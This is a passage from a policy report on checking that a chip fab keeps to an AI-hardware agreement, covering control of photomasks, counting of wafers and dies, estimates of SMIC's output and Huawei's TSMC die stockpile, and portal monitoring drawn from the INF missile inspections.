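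5. Inspectors give the mask a number and record some physical trait that would be hard to copy, such as the random errors of a few nanometres in the positions of its shapes. Spare masks go into sealed containers, and masks in use stay in a store under camera surveillance.
6. Each time a scanner loads a mask, a log records the mask, the scanner, the carrier and the number of wafers. Inspectors compare these entries with the register of masks and with the fab's production records.
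7. Inspectors witness the destruction of worn-out, outdated and rejected masks. Nearly 94% of masks passed in a 2018 survey by the eBeam Initiative (2018), an industry group, which implies about five rejects for every 80 good masks. A mask that the shop has rejected on paper may print perfectly well.

Experts would find the first step the hardest, because a layout can contain a backdoor from the start. *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* (Bellemare, 2024) distinguishes two things that users of secure chips currently take on trust: that the design is secure, and that the factory followed it. Controlling the masks addresses only the second. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) likewise counts untrusted suppliers among the severe security problems of features built into chips.

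In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) doubt that existing commercial security designs are good enough, partly because companies rush their chips to market. They consider OpenTitan and Caliptra, two open designs for roots of trust, better starting points. Even open designs can arouse suspicion. Aarne and Petrie mention speculation that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two published encryption standards. They recommend that rival states design the security circuit together and justify every choice to each other. If that fails, each bloc could supply its own processor, and the device would lock whenever the two processors' outputs differed.

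A common security circuit would also make masks easier to inspect, because inspectors could look for the same block of shapes in every chip design. They would still have to check the rest of the die, where a few wires could bypass the circuit.

### Comparing mask data with the layout

After splitting and correction, none of the masks for a dense layer looks like the layout. A straight wire may become a ragged shape on one mask, with assist bars beside it that are not in the layout, while its neighbours are on another mask. Comparing a mask directly with the layout would therefore show billions of differences.

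The most direct check is for inspectors to run the fab's own correction software and settings on the reference layout and compare the output with the mask data. This requires heavy computation. Mask makers in the 2017 survey took more than 21 hours on average to prepare data for masks of this class. A dishonest fab could also hide an instruction in its settings that deletes one particular shape, and the inspectors' run would delete it too, so inspectors would also have to read the settings.

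Alternatively, inspectors can calculate what the masks would print. They simulate how light passes through each mask and how the coating reacts, combine the simulated patterns for each layer, and compare the result with the layout. Fabs already run such simulations to find places likely to print badly. For an exact result, inspectors need the fab's correction model, which describes how its scanners, coatings and etching machines behave. Fabs guard these models because they contain years of work on improving yield.

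A rougher simulation could avoid most of this secrecy. The wavelength and basic optics of an immersion scanner are public, and a model built from them should predict the edges of printed shapes to within several nanometres. A break in a wire must be tens of nanometres wide, so the model should reveal it. But inspectors would still need to know how the masks combine. In one common method, a first mask prints evenly spaced parallel lines, the fab coats their sides with a thin film that becomes the final pattern, and a separate cut mask determines where the wires end. One extra opening in the cut mask could disconnect the licence check. It would look like millions of legitimate openings, and only a comparison with the layout would show that no wire should end there.

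The rough model could miss subtler sabotage, such as a wire so thin that it fails after a few weeks. The best arrangement is probably to run the full model on a computer that never leaves the fab and let inspectors take away only a list of mismatches. This would require access rules like those that protect other process secrets.

The effort is worthwhile because microscopes can miss changes that are plain in the data. *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues, 2026) studies an attacker who alters a legitimate layout on its way to production by swapping one standard cell for another. One person with access to the files could do this, and normal mask making would reproduce the change. The researchers found pairs of cells that function differently but look the same in microscope images of real chips, and used such pairs to design a backdoor for a small processor.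 Two cells that function differently must differ on at least one mask, so a complete comparison of the mask data would find the swap.

### The scanner log

These checks are of little use if the fab can put a different mask in the scanner, so the log of masks used is the most important record. The hypothetical line fills about 80 carriers a month and each carrier needs all 80 masks, so the log gains about 6,400 entries a month. Software can compare them with the register in seconds, but inspectors also need independent evidence that the entries are true, because the fab's own computers produce the log.

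Inspectors could install a camera where masks enter each scanner and record the number on every plate. They could also read the pulse count that the scanner's laser keeps for servicing. If the count were far higher than the logged wafers required, the scanner would have printed something not in the log. The register and the cameras would have to cover masks for phone processors too, or the fab could load an unapproved accelerator mask under a phone mask's number. With that coverage, the log would show a phone mask printing onto an accelerator wafer, unless the fab had also falsified the wafer's record.

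Aarne and Petrie suggest a stricter control for a plant that makes security processors, which is to lock the manufacturing machines so that they produce only the approved design until an international representative authorises another. This would be harder at SMIC, which prints many products on the same scanners and has had physical access to them for years. A scanner that identifies masks by barcode would also accept a forged barcode, so the lock would have to recognise the mask pattern itself.

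The closest precedent for controlling masks comes from the US military. In 2017 the Pentagon planned to spend $7.2 million on equipping a commercial mask shop for secret work down to 14 nm, and $2 million on support and staff. The Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2017) gives the purpose as protecting the release, manufacture and authentication of masks for chips that commercial fabs would then make. The Defense Microelectronics Activity, a US military agency, also accredits mask makers, and the aims in its *Trusted Supplier Program* include an assured chain of custody and protection against tampering. In both cases the government is the customer and wants the masks to be correct, but at a national fab the state, the designer and the mask shop might all help hide an incorrect one.

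### Ways around the control

A duplicate set of masks is the simplest way to make more accelerators with the approved design. One mask writer could produce 80 plates in about four weeks, and they would weigh about 26 kg without their pods. If the fab used them on the declared line, cameras at the scanners would record unregistered plates, or the same number in two places at once. If it sent them to another plant, inspectors at the first fab would have to notice the extra hours on the mask writer or the purchase of blank plates to detect this. The other plant would need almost the same process, because OPC fits a mask to the conditions in which it will print. Hua Hong may have such a process. A plant with a different process could start from the layout file and order its own masks, and inspectors have no practical way to stop someone copying a file.

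Fabs also have legitimate reasons to own duplicate masks. Averroes' *Photomask Inspection Guide* describes how fabs regularly inspect masks during use for haze, dirt and damage. A damaged mask with no spare could stop the production line. Inspectors would have to allow spares, register them like other masks and check their seals.

**Replacing a few metal masks** is cheaper and harder to spot. A chip's lower layers contain its transistors, and the metal layers above contain the wires that connect them. Designers often fix a mistake by changing only the wires, and a cheater could remove a licence check this way. In the earlier example, the fab uses a second version of one mask on every tenth wafer, or eight carriers a month. An accurate log would list an unregistered mask for those eight carriers. If the fab forged the mask's number, inspectors could still detect the substitution by measuring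 the mask again, provided they did so before someone swapped the approved one back. The fab needs only 35 wafers to make 1,000 altered accelerators, and a scanner can expose that many through one mask in about 17 minutes, so a half-hour camera failure would leave enough time.

The wires in the upper metal layers are so wide that many ordinary mask shops could make the masks and an old scanner could print them. The agreement could therefore require designers to run the governance feature's important connections only through the finest layers. It could also require a circuit that stops the processor when a connection is missing, so that no one could disable the feature by cutting a wire and still have a working processor.

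**Legitimate revisions** would take up more of the inspectors' time than cheating. Designers correct errors, and fabs adjust their OPC as a process matures, so the mask data can change even when the layout has not. Errors in data preparation were the leading reason for returned masks in the 2017 survey, at 28%. Replacing a mask of this class took 11 days on average in 2019, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *2019 eBeam Initiative Mask Makers Survey Results* (2019). If inspectors took a month to approve each revision, they would hold up production and soon face pressure to approve changes without checking them.

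Inspectors could work faster by comparing each revision with the version they had already approved. A small change to the layout affects OPC only within a micron or two, so most of the mask data should remain the same. A new OPC model changes shapes everywhere, so inspectors would need to repeat the complete check. Because a wafer spends three months on the line, its lower layers may come from old masks and its upper layers from new ones. The log must therefore record which version of each mask was used on each wafer carrier, and inspectors should approve only combinations that keep the governance features intact. Old masks must be sealed or destroyed promptly, especially when the revision fixed a weakness in a governance feature.

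Inspectors who watched only the declared mask shop would miss masks made at an undeclared one. Those masks would still have to be loaded into a scanner, so checking every mask at the declared fab's scanners would catch them there. If the masks were used at an undeclared fab instead, mask control would not detect them, and inspectors would have to look for the fab itself.

Even with perfect masks, the factory can still disable the feature with a fuse, with firmware that ignores it, or through a test mode left open. Experts can find the fuse and the test mode in the reference layout and ask what they are for. To learn how the factory has set them, inspectors have to supervise the later steps and test finished accelerators.

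### Printing without masks

An electron beam can also draw a pattern directly on a wafer, with no mask to register, but it is far too slow to produce whole chips in large numbers. Newer mask writers, which use many beams at once, took about 12 hours per mask in 2020, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *eBeam Initiative Surveys Report Upbeat Photomask Market Outlook*. A mask for the invented line holds one die of about 2 cm by 2 cm, and a wafer has 143 dies. A machine that drew on wafers at the same rate would need about 72 days to pattern one layer of one wafer, which an immersion scanner does in about 29 seconds. Even a machine a hundred times as fast would need about eight months to pattern one layer on the 346 wafers needed for 10,000 accelerators.

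A fab could print every layer with approved masks and then use an electron beam to change a single connection on each die. At four seconds per die, this would take about ten minutes per wafer, and one machine could alter 346 wafers in under three days. Checking the masks and their log entries would not reveal the change. Inspectors would have to notice the machine on the fab's tool list, or wafer carriers making an unexplained stop on their way through the line. They should therefore require a separate log and camera for any electron-beam writer that accepts whole 300 mm wafers.

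### What the masks establish about design and quantity

If inspectors have compared every mask with the reference layout and can trust the log, they have strong evidence that the declared wafers contain the agreed circuits. This is much better evidence about the design than they could get by cutting open a few dozen accelerators, because it covers every wafer. The main weakness is the custody of masks at the scanner, where someone could expose a small batch of wafers in a few minutes without surveillance.

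The same masks barely limit how many wafers a fab can print. Each immersion mask needs only about 16 hours in a scanner to print a declared output of 2,000 wafers a month. Printing 200 undeclared wafers as well would take another 96 minutes. With enough scanners, one set of masks could print 90,000 wafers a month, 45 times the declared output.

An unfalsified log would give a better figure, but exposures would still outnumber wafers, because the fab strips off the coating and prints a layer again when the pattern lands slightly out of place. If this happens to 2% of the wafers at each layer, the log will show about 480 extra exposures a year for each mask, more than the 346 wafers needed to make 10,000 missing accelerators. Inspectors could subtract the repeats if the log identified each wafer, but they would then rely on the fab's own wafer records, which they can test only by counting the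 wafers.

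## Counting wafers and dies

The same approved masks can print 2,000 wafers a month or many more, so inspectors have to count the wafers and then the dies cut from them. Nuclear inspectors keep similar accounts of plutonium and uranium, and most of their method would work in a fab.

### How nuclear inspectors account for material

The operator of a nuclear plant records everything that enters and leaves. About once a year it also cleans out its equipment and measures what is there. Inspectors check these figures and calculate the material balance:

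*unexplained difference = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock*

The IAEA calls this difference "material unaccounted for". It would be zero if every measurement were perfect and nobody had taken anything. In practice it rarely is, because scales and chemical analyses have errors, and some material sticks to pipes or goes out with the waste. Inspectors estimate the combined measurement error and judge whether the difference is too large for error to explain.

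In a large plant, the measurement error alone can equal the plutonium needed for many bombs. If a plant extracts 8,000 kg of plutonium a year from spent fuel and measures it with a standard error of 1%, the error is 80 kg. For inspectors to have a 95% chance of detecting a loss, with false alarms in 5% of balances, the loss has to be about 3.3 times the error, or 264 kg. That is enough for 33 bombs at the IAEA's figure of 8 kg each. In 2003 Japan reported that the plutonium measured at its Tokai plant over 25 years was 206 kg less than the fuel should have contained. Officials later traced most of the shortfall to waste and radioactive decay, leaving 59 kg unexplained.

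Accounts are far more exact when inspectors can count items one by one. The fuel in most power reactors comes in large assemblies, and a single missing assembly is a serious finding. Wafers and dies are countable too, so a fab's unexplained difference should be zero. Errors arise when inspectors accept an estimate instead of a count.

### The wafer account

For wafers, the balance reads:

*opening unfinished wafers + wafers started = wafers finished + wafers scrapped or sampled + closing unfinished wafers + unexplained difference*

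In an ordinary month, the hypothetical line begins with 6,000 unfinished wafers, starts 2,000 more, finishes 2,000 and still has 6,000 unfinished at the end. Ten thousand accelerators need only 346 wafers, so the count has to be nearly exact. Inspectors can achieve this by accounting for each wafer individually, because 300 mm wafers usually carry a laser-written code that the fab reads throughout production.

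A shortage is easiest to hide among the unfinished wafers. If the fab said that production had slowed by five days, about 330 more wafers would be expected on the line, and the fab could list wafers there that had in fact left, so inspectors would have to look. The 6,000 wafers fill about 240 carriers, and 346 missing wafers would leave at least 14 of these empty or filled with blanks. If inspectors picked 36 carriers at random, they would have a 90% chance of including at least one of the 14. A wafer sorter can read every code in clean air, so inspectors would not need to open the carriers by hand. Because a code on a blank wafer proves little, they should also check that the wafers have the pattern expected at that stage.

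Inspectors should check scrap just as carefully. The output figures for the invented line assume that it finishes every wafer it starts, but real fabs break some wafers and ruin others through mistakes. If the line declared 2% of its wafers as scrap, it would write off 480 a year, enough for about 13,900 accelerators. A wafer falsely declared as scrap could continue through the line under another code, so inspectors should see each scrapped wafer, read its code and watch someone crush it. When a wafer shatters inside a machine, they can weigh the fragments to check that they add up to a whole wafer, which weighs about 128 grams.

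Fabs also use many wafers that never become chips. They run bare wafers through machines to check for dust or measure film thickness, and they fill empty furnace slots with dummies. If the invented fab buys 6,000 test wafers a year, the 346 wafers needed for 10,000 undeclared accelerators would be less than 6% of them. Purchase records are a poor check for this kind of disguise, because fabs strip, polish and reuse test wafers. The number of printed layers is more revealing, since a test wafer needs few or none and an accelerator wafer needs all 80 masks. The agreement could therefore count any wafer with more than, say, 20 printed layers as a production wafer, whatever the fab calls it. This would include the complete wafers that engineers make to try out a process change, which also contain working dies.

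### Checking the production database

All these figures come from the fab's production database, which assigns carriers and settings to each machine and records when the work was done. If a wafer goes through 1,000 steps, the invented line's 960 carriers a year produce about 960,000 entries. No fab of this kind can work without such a record, and faking one convincingly would take a lot of work because the entries have to match the logs of hundreds of machines.

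A fab would find it easier to keep the true database and show inspectors a copy that leaves out 14 carriers. To detect this, inspectors need counts from their own instruments. They could fix a sealed sensor to the loading door of a machine, where a robot arm takes in one wafer at a time, and compare the sensor's total with the database they were shown.

Etching machines are a better place to count wafers than scanners, because a fab cannot undo an etch and a wafer normally goes through each etching step once. Counters on the scanners would have the same weakness as the mask log, since repeated exposures could hide the 346 wafers.

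Etching machines also process bare wafers, especially after cleaning, and one machine may etch several layers, so the sensor should be a camera that reads each wafer's code. If the fab gave two wafers the same code, the camera would record that code twice at the same etching step. Inspectors could monitor one early, one middle and one late step to detect wafers that joined the line halfway or disappeared before the end. They would have to monitor every machine able to do each chosen step, including any that the fab says is out of use.

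### From wafers to dies

Outsiders usually estimate the number of dies on a wafer with a formula. For a wafer of radius *r* and a roughly square die of area *A*, it is

*dies per wafer = πr²/A − 2πr/√(2A)*

The first term is the area of the wafer divided by the area of a die. Subtracting the second term, the wafer's circumference divided by the diagonal of a die, accounts for the incomplete dies around the rim. With a radius of 150 mm and a die of 400 mm², the result is 176.7 − 33.3, or about 143. Inspectors at the fab don't need the formula, because they can count the die positions on a finished wafer.

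The formula is useful for checking published claims. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) write in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, a study by the research firm SemiAnalysis, that at most 20,000 SMIC wafers a month would yield millions of Ascend dies a month. But a wafer has room for only about 80 dies of the Ascend 910C's size, so 20,000 wafers would yield about 1.6 million dies even if none were defective.

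How many of the dies work depends on the defect density, *D*. If fatal flaws fall at random, a die has *AD* of them on average, and the chance that it has none is

*yield = e^(−AD)*

The hypothetical die covers 4 cm² and the declared defect density is 0.20 per cm², so dies average 0.8 defects each and the Poisson model gives a yield of 45%. The line's 2,000 wafers a month contain 286,000 dies, of which about 128,500 work.

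Real flaws tend to cluster. When several hit the same die, they leave more of the others intact, so the Poisson model underestimates the yield of large dies. Murphy's model lets the defect density vary from place to place and gives a yield of ((1 − e^(−AD))/AD)². The negative binomial model, (1 + AD/α)^(−α), adds a parameter α, which is smaller when flaws cluster more. For the invented die, Murphy's model predicts a yield of 47%, and the negative binomial model with α = 3 predicts 49%. With the same declared defect density, estimated output would then be 732,000 or 760,000 accelerators a year instead of the Poisson model's 694,000, a difference of several times the detection goal of 10,000.

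### How a small error in yield hides accelerators

Suppose the invented fab declares a defect density of 0.20 when the true figure is 0.18. The true yield is then 48.7%, and each wafer has on average about 5 more good dies than the fab declares. Over a year, this adds up to about 128,000 dies, or 58,000 finished accelerators. The wafer account still balances because the fab has declared every wafer.

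The fab might not have to lie at first, because a declaration that was accurate in January could be out of date by the summer. Yields generally rise as engineers gain experience with a process, and Patel and colleagues think SMIC is very likely to exceed their own conservative forecasts. To limit the error to 10,000 accelerators, inspectors would have to know the defect density to within 0.004 per cm², which is less than 2% of its value.

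They would also need a separate figure for each process. In *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?*, Ahmad and Wagner (2026) took apart a Huawei phone processor made on SMIC's newest process and concluded that its finest wires need a form of patterning that adds masks and makes alignment more critical than on the older N+2 process. When TrendForce, a market research firm, reviewed China's advanced processes, it reported that N+2 still had the best yield and stability.

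Inspectors could measure the yield by testing wafers chosen at random. If flaws fell at random, the number of good dies would vary from wafer to wafer by about 6, which is more than the 5 dies the fab is hiding, but an average over 14 wafers would reveal the discrepancy. Detecting a discrepancy of 10,000 accelerators a year would take about 450 wafers, and more in practice because flaws cluster. Inspectors would also need the fab's test programs and a tester they could trust. This is feasible as an occasional check, but there is a simpler way to keep the account.

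### Counting the rejects

The total number of dies is certain, because a year's 24,000 wafers contain 143 dies each, or 3,432,000 in all. If inspectors account for every die, including those that don't work, they no longer need to know the yield.

| Where the invented line's dies go in a year | Dies |
|---|---|
| Rejected at wafer test | 1,890,000 |
| In packages that fail | 154,000 |
| In finished accelerators | 1,388,000 |
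| Total | 3,432,000 |

If the true defect density were 0.18, only about 1,761,000 dies would fail at wafer test, and the fab would need another 128,000 rejects to match its declaration. It could make up the number with good dies, but it would lose them, because every die must be either registered or crushed, and inspectors would watch the crushing.

The usual way of cutting wafers makes it easier to count the dies. Before sawing, the packaging company sticks the wafer to adhesive tape stretched across a frame. A machine then lifts off the good dies, following a map from the wafer test, and leaves the rejects on the tape in their original positions. A photograph of the frame would show, for example, 64 gaps and 79 remaining dies. The invented line fills about 66 frames a day, so one camera could photograph them all, and software could compare the gaps with the number of dies sent to assembly.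 The photographs would also expose accelerator wafers that the fab had recorded as phone processors, because a wafer holds many more phone processors than accelerators. Ahmad and Wagner measured the phone processor at about 140 mm², which gives around 450 dies per wafer.

Someone could still remove good dies and fill the gaps with worthless pieces of silicon. To make 10,000 accelerators a year this way, the fab would need about 22,200 dies, or 1.2% of the declared rejects. If inspectors examined about 200 rejects a year, chosen at random from the frames, they would have a 90% chance of finding at least one fake. They would only have to confirm under a microscope that each piece was a real accelerator die. They could then crush the frames, which would hold about 1.4 tonnes of silicon a year if the dies are at full thickness. Weighing the debris would add little, because blank silicon weighs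 the same.

Engineers will want to keep some rejected dies to find out why they failed. If the fab kept 1,000 working dies a month by falsely labelling them as rejects, it could make 5,400 accelerators a year from them. Inspectors should therefore count these samples when engineers take them and again when they return them, and keep unused ones under seal.

### Partly working dies

A rejected chip may still work, because rejection is a commercial judgement. Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026* reports that four out of five of Cambricon's chips from SMIC miss their targets, including chips that run too slowly or need the wrong voltage. It adds that Cambricon could sell some of these as lesser products.

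Designers plan for this. *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, explains that Nvidia builds spare circuits into its chips and can blow fuses to switch off damaged parts, and that nearly all advanced chips have some such provision. After the United States restricted exports of the A100 in 2022, Nvidia also blew fuses on undamaged A100s to slow their connections to other chips, and sold them to China as the A800. So a die sold in a lower grade may be damaged or fully working.

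If one in five of the invented line's rejects could run with some cores switched off, they would make about 170,000 slower accelerators a year, equal to a quarter of the declared output. The designer would have a strong commercial reason to use them. An agreement need not forbid this, but it should require the fab to enter each of these dies in the account like any other and the finished accelerators to carry the same governance features. Inspectors should count them regardless of grade. The rule should also cover single-die products, since the packaging company could divert a die meant for a modest single-die card into a two-die accelerator before assembly.

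### Packaging losses

The packaging plant has its own yield, which creates a second opportunity to cheat. The invented line loses 10% of its 771,000 packages. Outsiders know little about the losses of Chinese packagers. Epoch AI assumes that 80% of Huawei's packages succeed. CSIS's industry sources gave a figure of about 75% for the Ascend 910C. TrendForce (2025) described this as the share of units that "have completed" packaging, but it more likely means the share that survive it. The headline figure in Wccftech's *China's Huawei Can Make ~750,000 Advanced AI Chips Despite US Sanctions* fits this reading, because CSIS was describing enough dies for a million units, and 75% of a million is 750,000.

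If the invented line declared a 25% loss and really lost 10%, it could hide about 116,000 finished accelerators a year, twice as many as the false defect density would hide. Inspectors should therefore count failed packages whole, about 210 a day at the true loss rate, and watch them being destroyed. Packagers will object to the destruction because a failed package contains two expensive dies and four memory stacks, some of which still work. If they want to repair a package or sell it with one memory stack switched off, it should stay in the account until it is registered or crushed. The memory stacks also provide a separate count of accelerators, because every package uses four.

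### What outsiders know about SMIC

Without such accounts, estimates of Chinese production differ widely. Patel and colleagues put SMIC's capacity for 7 nm-class and better chips at 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, and called this conservative. TrendForce's *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (2026) cites a February 2026 report in the Japanese newspaper Nikkei, whose sources put current output much lower, at fewer than 20,000 wafers a month, with a target of 100,000 within one to two years. This figure is for the whole country, including Hua Hong and several chipmakers linked to Huawei.

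Neither TrendForce nor Reuters' *Top Chinese chipmakers plan to boost advanced chip output, Nikkei reports* (2026) specifies whether Nikkei meant wafers per month, but it must have, because a yearly figure would be too small to cover Huawei's phone processors alone. Huawei has shipped more than 100 million Kirin phone processors since 2023, according to the Vietnamese newspaper Báo Hà Tĩnh's *Huawei xuất xưởng hơn 100 triệu chip Kirin*. If all of them were about 140 mm² and 70% of the dies worked, which is Epoch AI's assumption for an earlier Kirin, they took nearly 9,000 wafers a month. That would leave fewer than 11,000 wafers a month for everything else on Nikkei's figure, and about 36,000 on SemiAnalysis's. With the invented line's die and yield, 11,000 wafers a month would be enough for 3.8 million accelerators a year, and 36,000 would be enough for 12.5 million.

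Part of the gap may come from comparing output with capacity, since a new line can take many months to fill. SMIC's published results don't show which estimate is right, because either is a possible share of the company's total capacity. AnySilicon reports that total as about 1.097 million wafers a month in the second quarter of 2026, counted as 200 mm wafers, which is about 490,000 wafers of 300 mm by area. Advanced chips would take up about 12% of it on SemiAnalysis's estimate for 2026 and 4% or less on Nikkei's.

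SMIC's newest utilization figure also combines old and new processes. The company used 97.3% of its capacity in the third quarter of 2026, according to The Standard's *SMIC Q3 net profit surges 123pc to US$428.4m*. In November its co-chief executive, Zhao Haijun, said the industry expected a severe capacity shortage in 2027, lasting until at least mid-2028, according to Global Times' *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates*. If the advanced lines are that full, a state could make many undeclared accelerators there only by turning away other orders, and those customers might reveal that they had been refused.

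Yield estimates vary as much as capacity estimates. The table applies several of them to the invented line's 24,000 wafers a year.

| Assumption | Defects per cm² | Die yield | Accelerators a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| True figure in the example of false reporting | 0.18 | 49% | 752,000 |
| The invented line's declaration | 0.20 | 45% | 694,000 |
| Epoch AI's assumption for the Kirin | 0.26 | 35% | 545,000 |
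| Cambricon's reported yield | 0.40 | 20% | 309,000 |

The last row applies Cambricon's yield directly to the invented die, although the company's dies may differ in size. That yield also counts working chips that miss their speed targets as failures, so the defect density in that row is probably too high. An outsider who knew the exact number of wafers could still misjudge the number of accelerators by a factor of two.

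Forecasts of finished accelerators have been unreliable too. Patel and colleagues estimated that Huawei would ship 805,000 Ascends in 2025 and expected production to fall in 2026 unless the company obtained more foreign memory. Báo Hà Tĩnh reports that Huawei shipped 572,000 in the first half of 2026, up from 300,000 a year earlier, but doesn't give a source. Outside estimates might reveal that a declaration is wrong by half, but they could not reveal a shortfall of 10,000.

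A count at SMIC would also cover a shrinking share of Chinese production over time. Ahmad and Wagner report that SMIC is licensing its N+2 and N+3 processes to Hua Hong at the government's direction. Each new plant would need its own accounts from its first wafer.

### The opening stock

The largest known difficulty with the opening stock in China is a store of dies that were not made in Chinese fabs. In October 2024, BNN Bloomberg's *Huawei Technologies' latest AI processors were made by TSMC* (2024) reported that the research firm TechInsights had taken apart an Ascend 910B and found a die from TSMC, which US rules barred from supplying Huawei without a licence. Bloomberg's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025) reported that a later TechInsights teardown found TSMC dies in the 910C.

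CSIS published the first estimate of the number of dies. Government officials told CSIS that TSMC had made more than 2 million Ascend 910B dies and that Huawei had all of them (quoted in Tom's Hardware, *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC*). Patel and colleagues later put the total at more than 2.9 million. Each 910C uses two dies, so the extra 900,000 would be enough for about 340,000 accelerators even if a quarter of the packages failed.

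The CSIS and SemiAnalysis figures could describe the same wafers. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei bought roughly $500 million of wafers through a front company. At an assumed price of $10,000 each, that would buy 50,000 wafers, which hold about 4 million dies. CSIS's figure would then correspond to a yield of 50% and SemiAnalysis's to 72%. TSMC's shipping records would show the number of wafers, but not how many of the dies worked.

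It is also unclear how many TSMC dies are left. Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascends in 2024 and 805,000 in 2025, which together contained at least 2 million dies. If 20% of packages were lost in assembly, Huawei would have used about 2.5 million. Some of these came from SMIC, and each of those left one more TSMC die in the stockpile. At the end of 2025, the stockpile could have been nearly empty or held more than a million dies, which would fit easily in a small warehouse. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues expected the stockpile to run out within nine months.

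An agreement would therefore have to make the state declare all loose dies in the country, wherever they came from, and bring them to a few stores where inspectors could count and seal them. Packaging plants would then draw dies from these stores, and the withdrawals would be recorded in the same account as new dies. Negotiators would also have to decide how to handle governance features for the old dies, whose designs predate any agreement. They could let Huawei use the dies without the features, require a separate security chip in each package, or pay for the dies and have them crushed.

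If the state kept some dies back, inspectors might still find out. TechInsights could tell from a die's silicon which company had made it, and inspectors could do the same with accelerators in data centres. Once the declared stock was used up, a newly packaged accelerator with a TSMC die would be evidence of an undeclared store. Dies that SMIC made before the first inspection would be harder to recognise, because they might look identical to later ones.

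## Monitoring what leaves the plant

The wafer account balances only if every wafer that leaves the fab is recorded. The United States and the Soviet Union faced a similar problem with missiles, and from 1988 each kept inspectors living beside one of the other's missile plants to watch the exits and the fence day and night. This is called portal monitoring. Baker counts three plants where the two countries used it, and he includes it in his plan for fabs.

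### Votkinsk and Magna

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of December 1987 banned a class of land-based missiles that included the Soviet SS-20. The plant at Votkinsk, near the Urals, had assembled the SS-20 and continued to assemble the SS-25, a longer-range missile that the treaty allowed. The SS-25 left the plant in a closed canister on a special railcar, both of which resembled those used for the SS-20.

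The SS-20 and SS-25 differed mainly on the inside. According to *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, a history of the two missions, the SS-20 had two stages and the SS-25 had three. The second stage was 2.87 metres long in the SS-20 and 3.07 metres in the SS-25, so inspectors had to tell the banned SS-20 from the SS-25 by a difference of 20 cm. This left little room for error, because when the two sides measured missiles covered by the treaty, they accepted results within 3% of the declared figure. An SS-20 stage measured at 3% too long and an SS-25 stage measured at 3% too short would have differed by about 2 cm.

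The treaty allowed up to 30 American inspectors to live at Votkinsk for up to 13 years. They could watch the gate around the clock and patrol the perimeter, but they could not enter the plant. The Soviet Union had the same rights at a plant in Magna, Utah, that had made rocket motors for the banned American Pershing II. The first teams, 24 Americans and 21 Soviets, arrived on 2 July 1988.

Size limits kept the work manageable, because most of the 400 to 500 vehicles that entered and left the Magna plant each week were too small to carry a missile stage. The two governments set the final limits in their December 1989 *Memorandum of Agreement Regarding the Implementation of the Verification Provisions*. At Magna, inspectors could look inside any vehicle able to carry a load at least 3.25 metres long and 1.02 metres across. At Votkinsk, the limit was a length of 14 metres. Inspectors had only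 one rail line and one road to watch at Votkinsk, but a main gate and two other exits at Magna. They had to announce their perimeter patrols in advance, and on patrol they could check only that the fence was intact and that nobody had moved anything over or through it.

The Americans could not tell which missile was in a canister by looking into the railcar, so they were allowed to choose a missile eight times a year and have its canister opened. If Votkinsk had shipped 80 missiles a year (an invented figure) and 10 had been SS-20s, eight random openings would have had a 67% chance of finding at least one. If only one had been an SS-20, the chance would have been 10%. The openings were a deterrent, and the Americans also wanted to X-ray every missile.

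### The CargoScan dispute

The X-ray machine, called CargoScan, was large enough to scan a railcar. The Americans first used it on a missile in March 1990, 21 months after the treaty took effect.

Part of the delay began with the negotiations. Ritter, one of the first inspectors at Votkinsk, writes in *A Nuclear Weapons Treaty Died Today* that the Soviets disclosed the resemblance between the two missiles only in November 1987, weeks before the signing. Negotiators added portal monitoring at the last moment and left the details to technical experts. The inspectors arrived with clipboards and tape measures. They needed almost ten months to install the control centre, and they gave up on the rail scales, which were too complicated to maintain.

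The United States declared CargoScan operational in February 1990. Soviet officials objected to the joint operating procedures, the X-ray safety rules and the arrangements for storing its magnetic tapes. On 1 March they announced that a railcar carrying a missile was leaving. The Americans measured it by hand and asked to scan it, but the Soviets refused. Both sides agreed to leave the railcar in a building in the American compound, under constant American watch, while their governments discussed the matter.

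On the evening of 9 March, the Soviets announced that they were removing the railcar. The American commander protested that they were denying his government its treaty rights. He had the railcar photographed and asked the Soviets to open the canister, which they did. Two more railcars with missiles left the same day after inspection by hand, without an X-ray and over American objections. The US Secretary of State protested to the Soviet foreign minister, and both countries sent experts to Votkinsk. After five days of talks, they agreed on changes that met the Soviet concerns without reducing what the machine was allowed to do. By the end of March, the Americans were scanning missiles.

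The treaty already gave the Americans the right to take such images, and the memorandum signed ten weeks before the dispute covered the equipment. The two sides still disagreed about how to run the machine day to day. Negotiators of the next treaty, the 1991 Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), put more of these details in the text from the beginning. The U.S. Department of State's *START Treaty Annex 9 to the Inspection Protocol* lists the equipment for portal monitoring and how it is to be used.

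An agreement on fabs should do the same, and inspectors should test the whole procedure at a working plant before the agreement takes effect. It should also specify what happens to finished goods when a machine breaks down or the two sides disagree. The first railcar waited more than a week, and in nine days the hypothetical fab would finish about 24 carriers of wafers, enough for some 17,000 accelerators. Customers would soon demand their chips. A sensible rule would let inspectors open and check the goods by hand whenever a scanner was unavailable.

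The INF memorandum also has a procedure for equipment that the host might suspect of spying. Before the Americans or Soviets could use a radiation detector on the other's territory, they had to bring three. The host chose one to buy and had at least 30 days to study it. A fab could likewise choose one of several identical scanners and take it apart.

### From railcars to wafer carriers

A fab's products are far smaller than missiles, and it has more ways out.

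| | Missile plant at Votkinsk | Hypothetical fab |
|---|---|---|
| Unit that leaves | A canister that fills a railcar | A carrier about 40 cm on each side |
| Contents | One missile | 25 wafers with about 3,600 dies, enough for about 720 accelerators |
| Permitted item that looks similar | SS-25 | Wafer of phone processors |
| Visible difference once open | 20 cm in the length of one stage | About 450 dies on the wafer instead of 143 |
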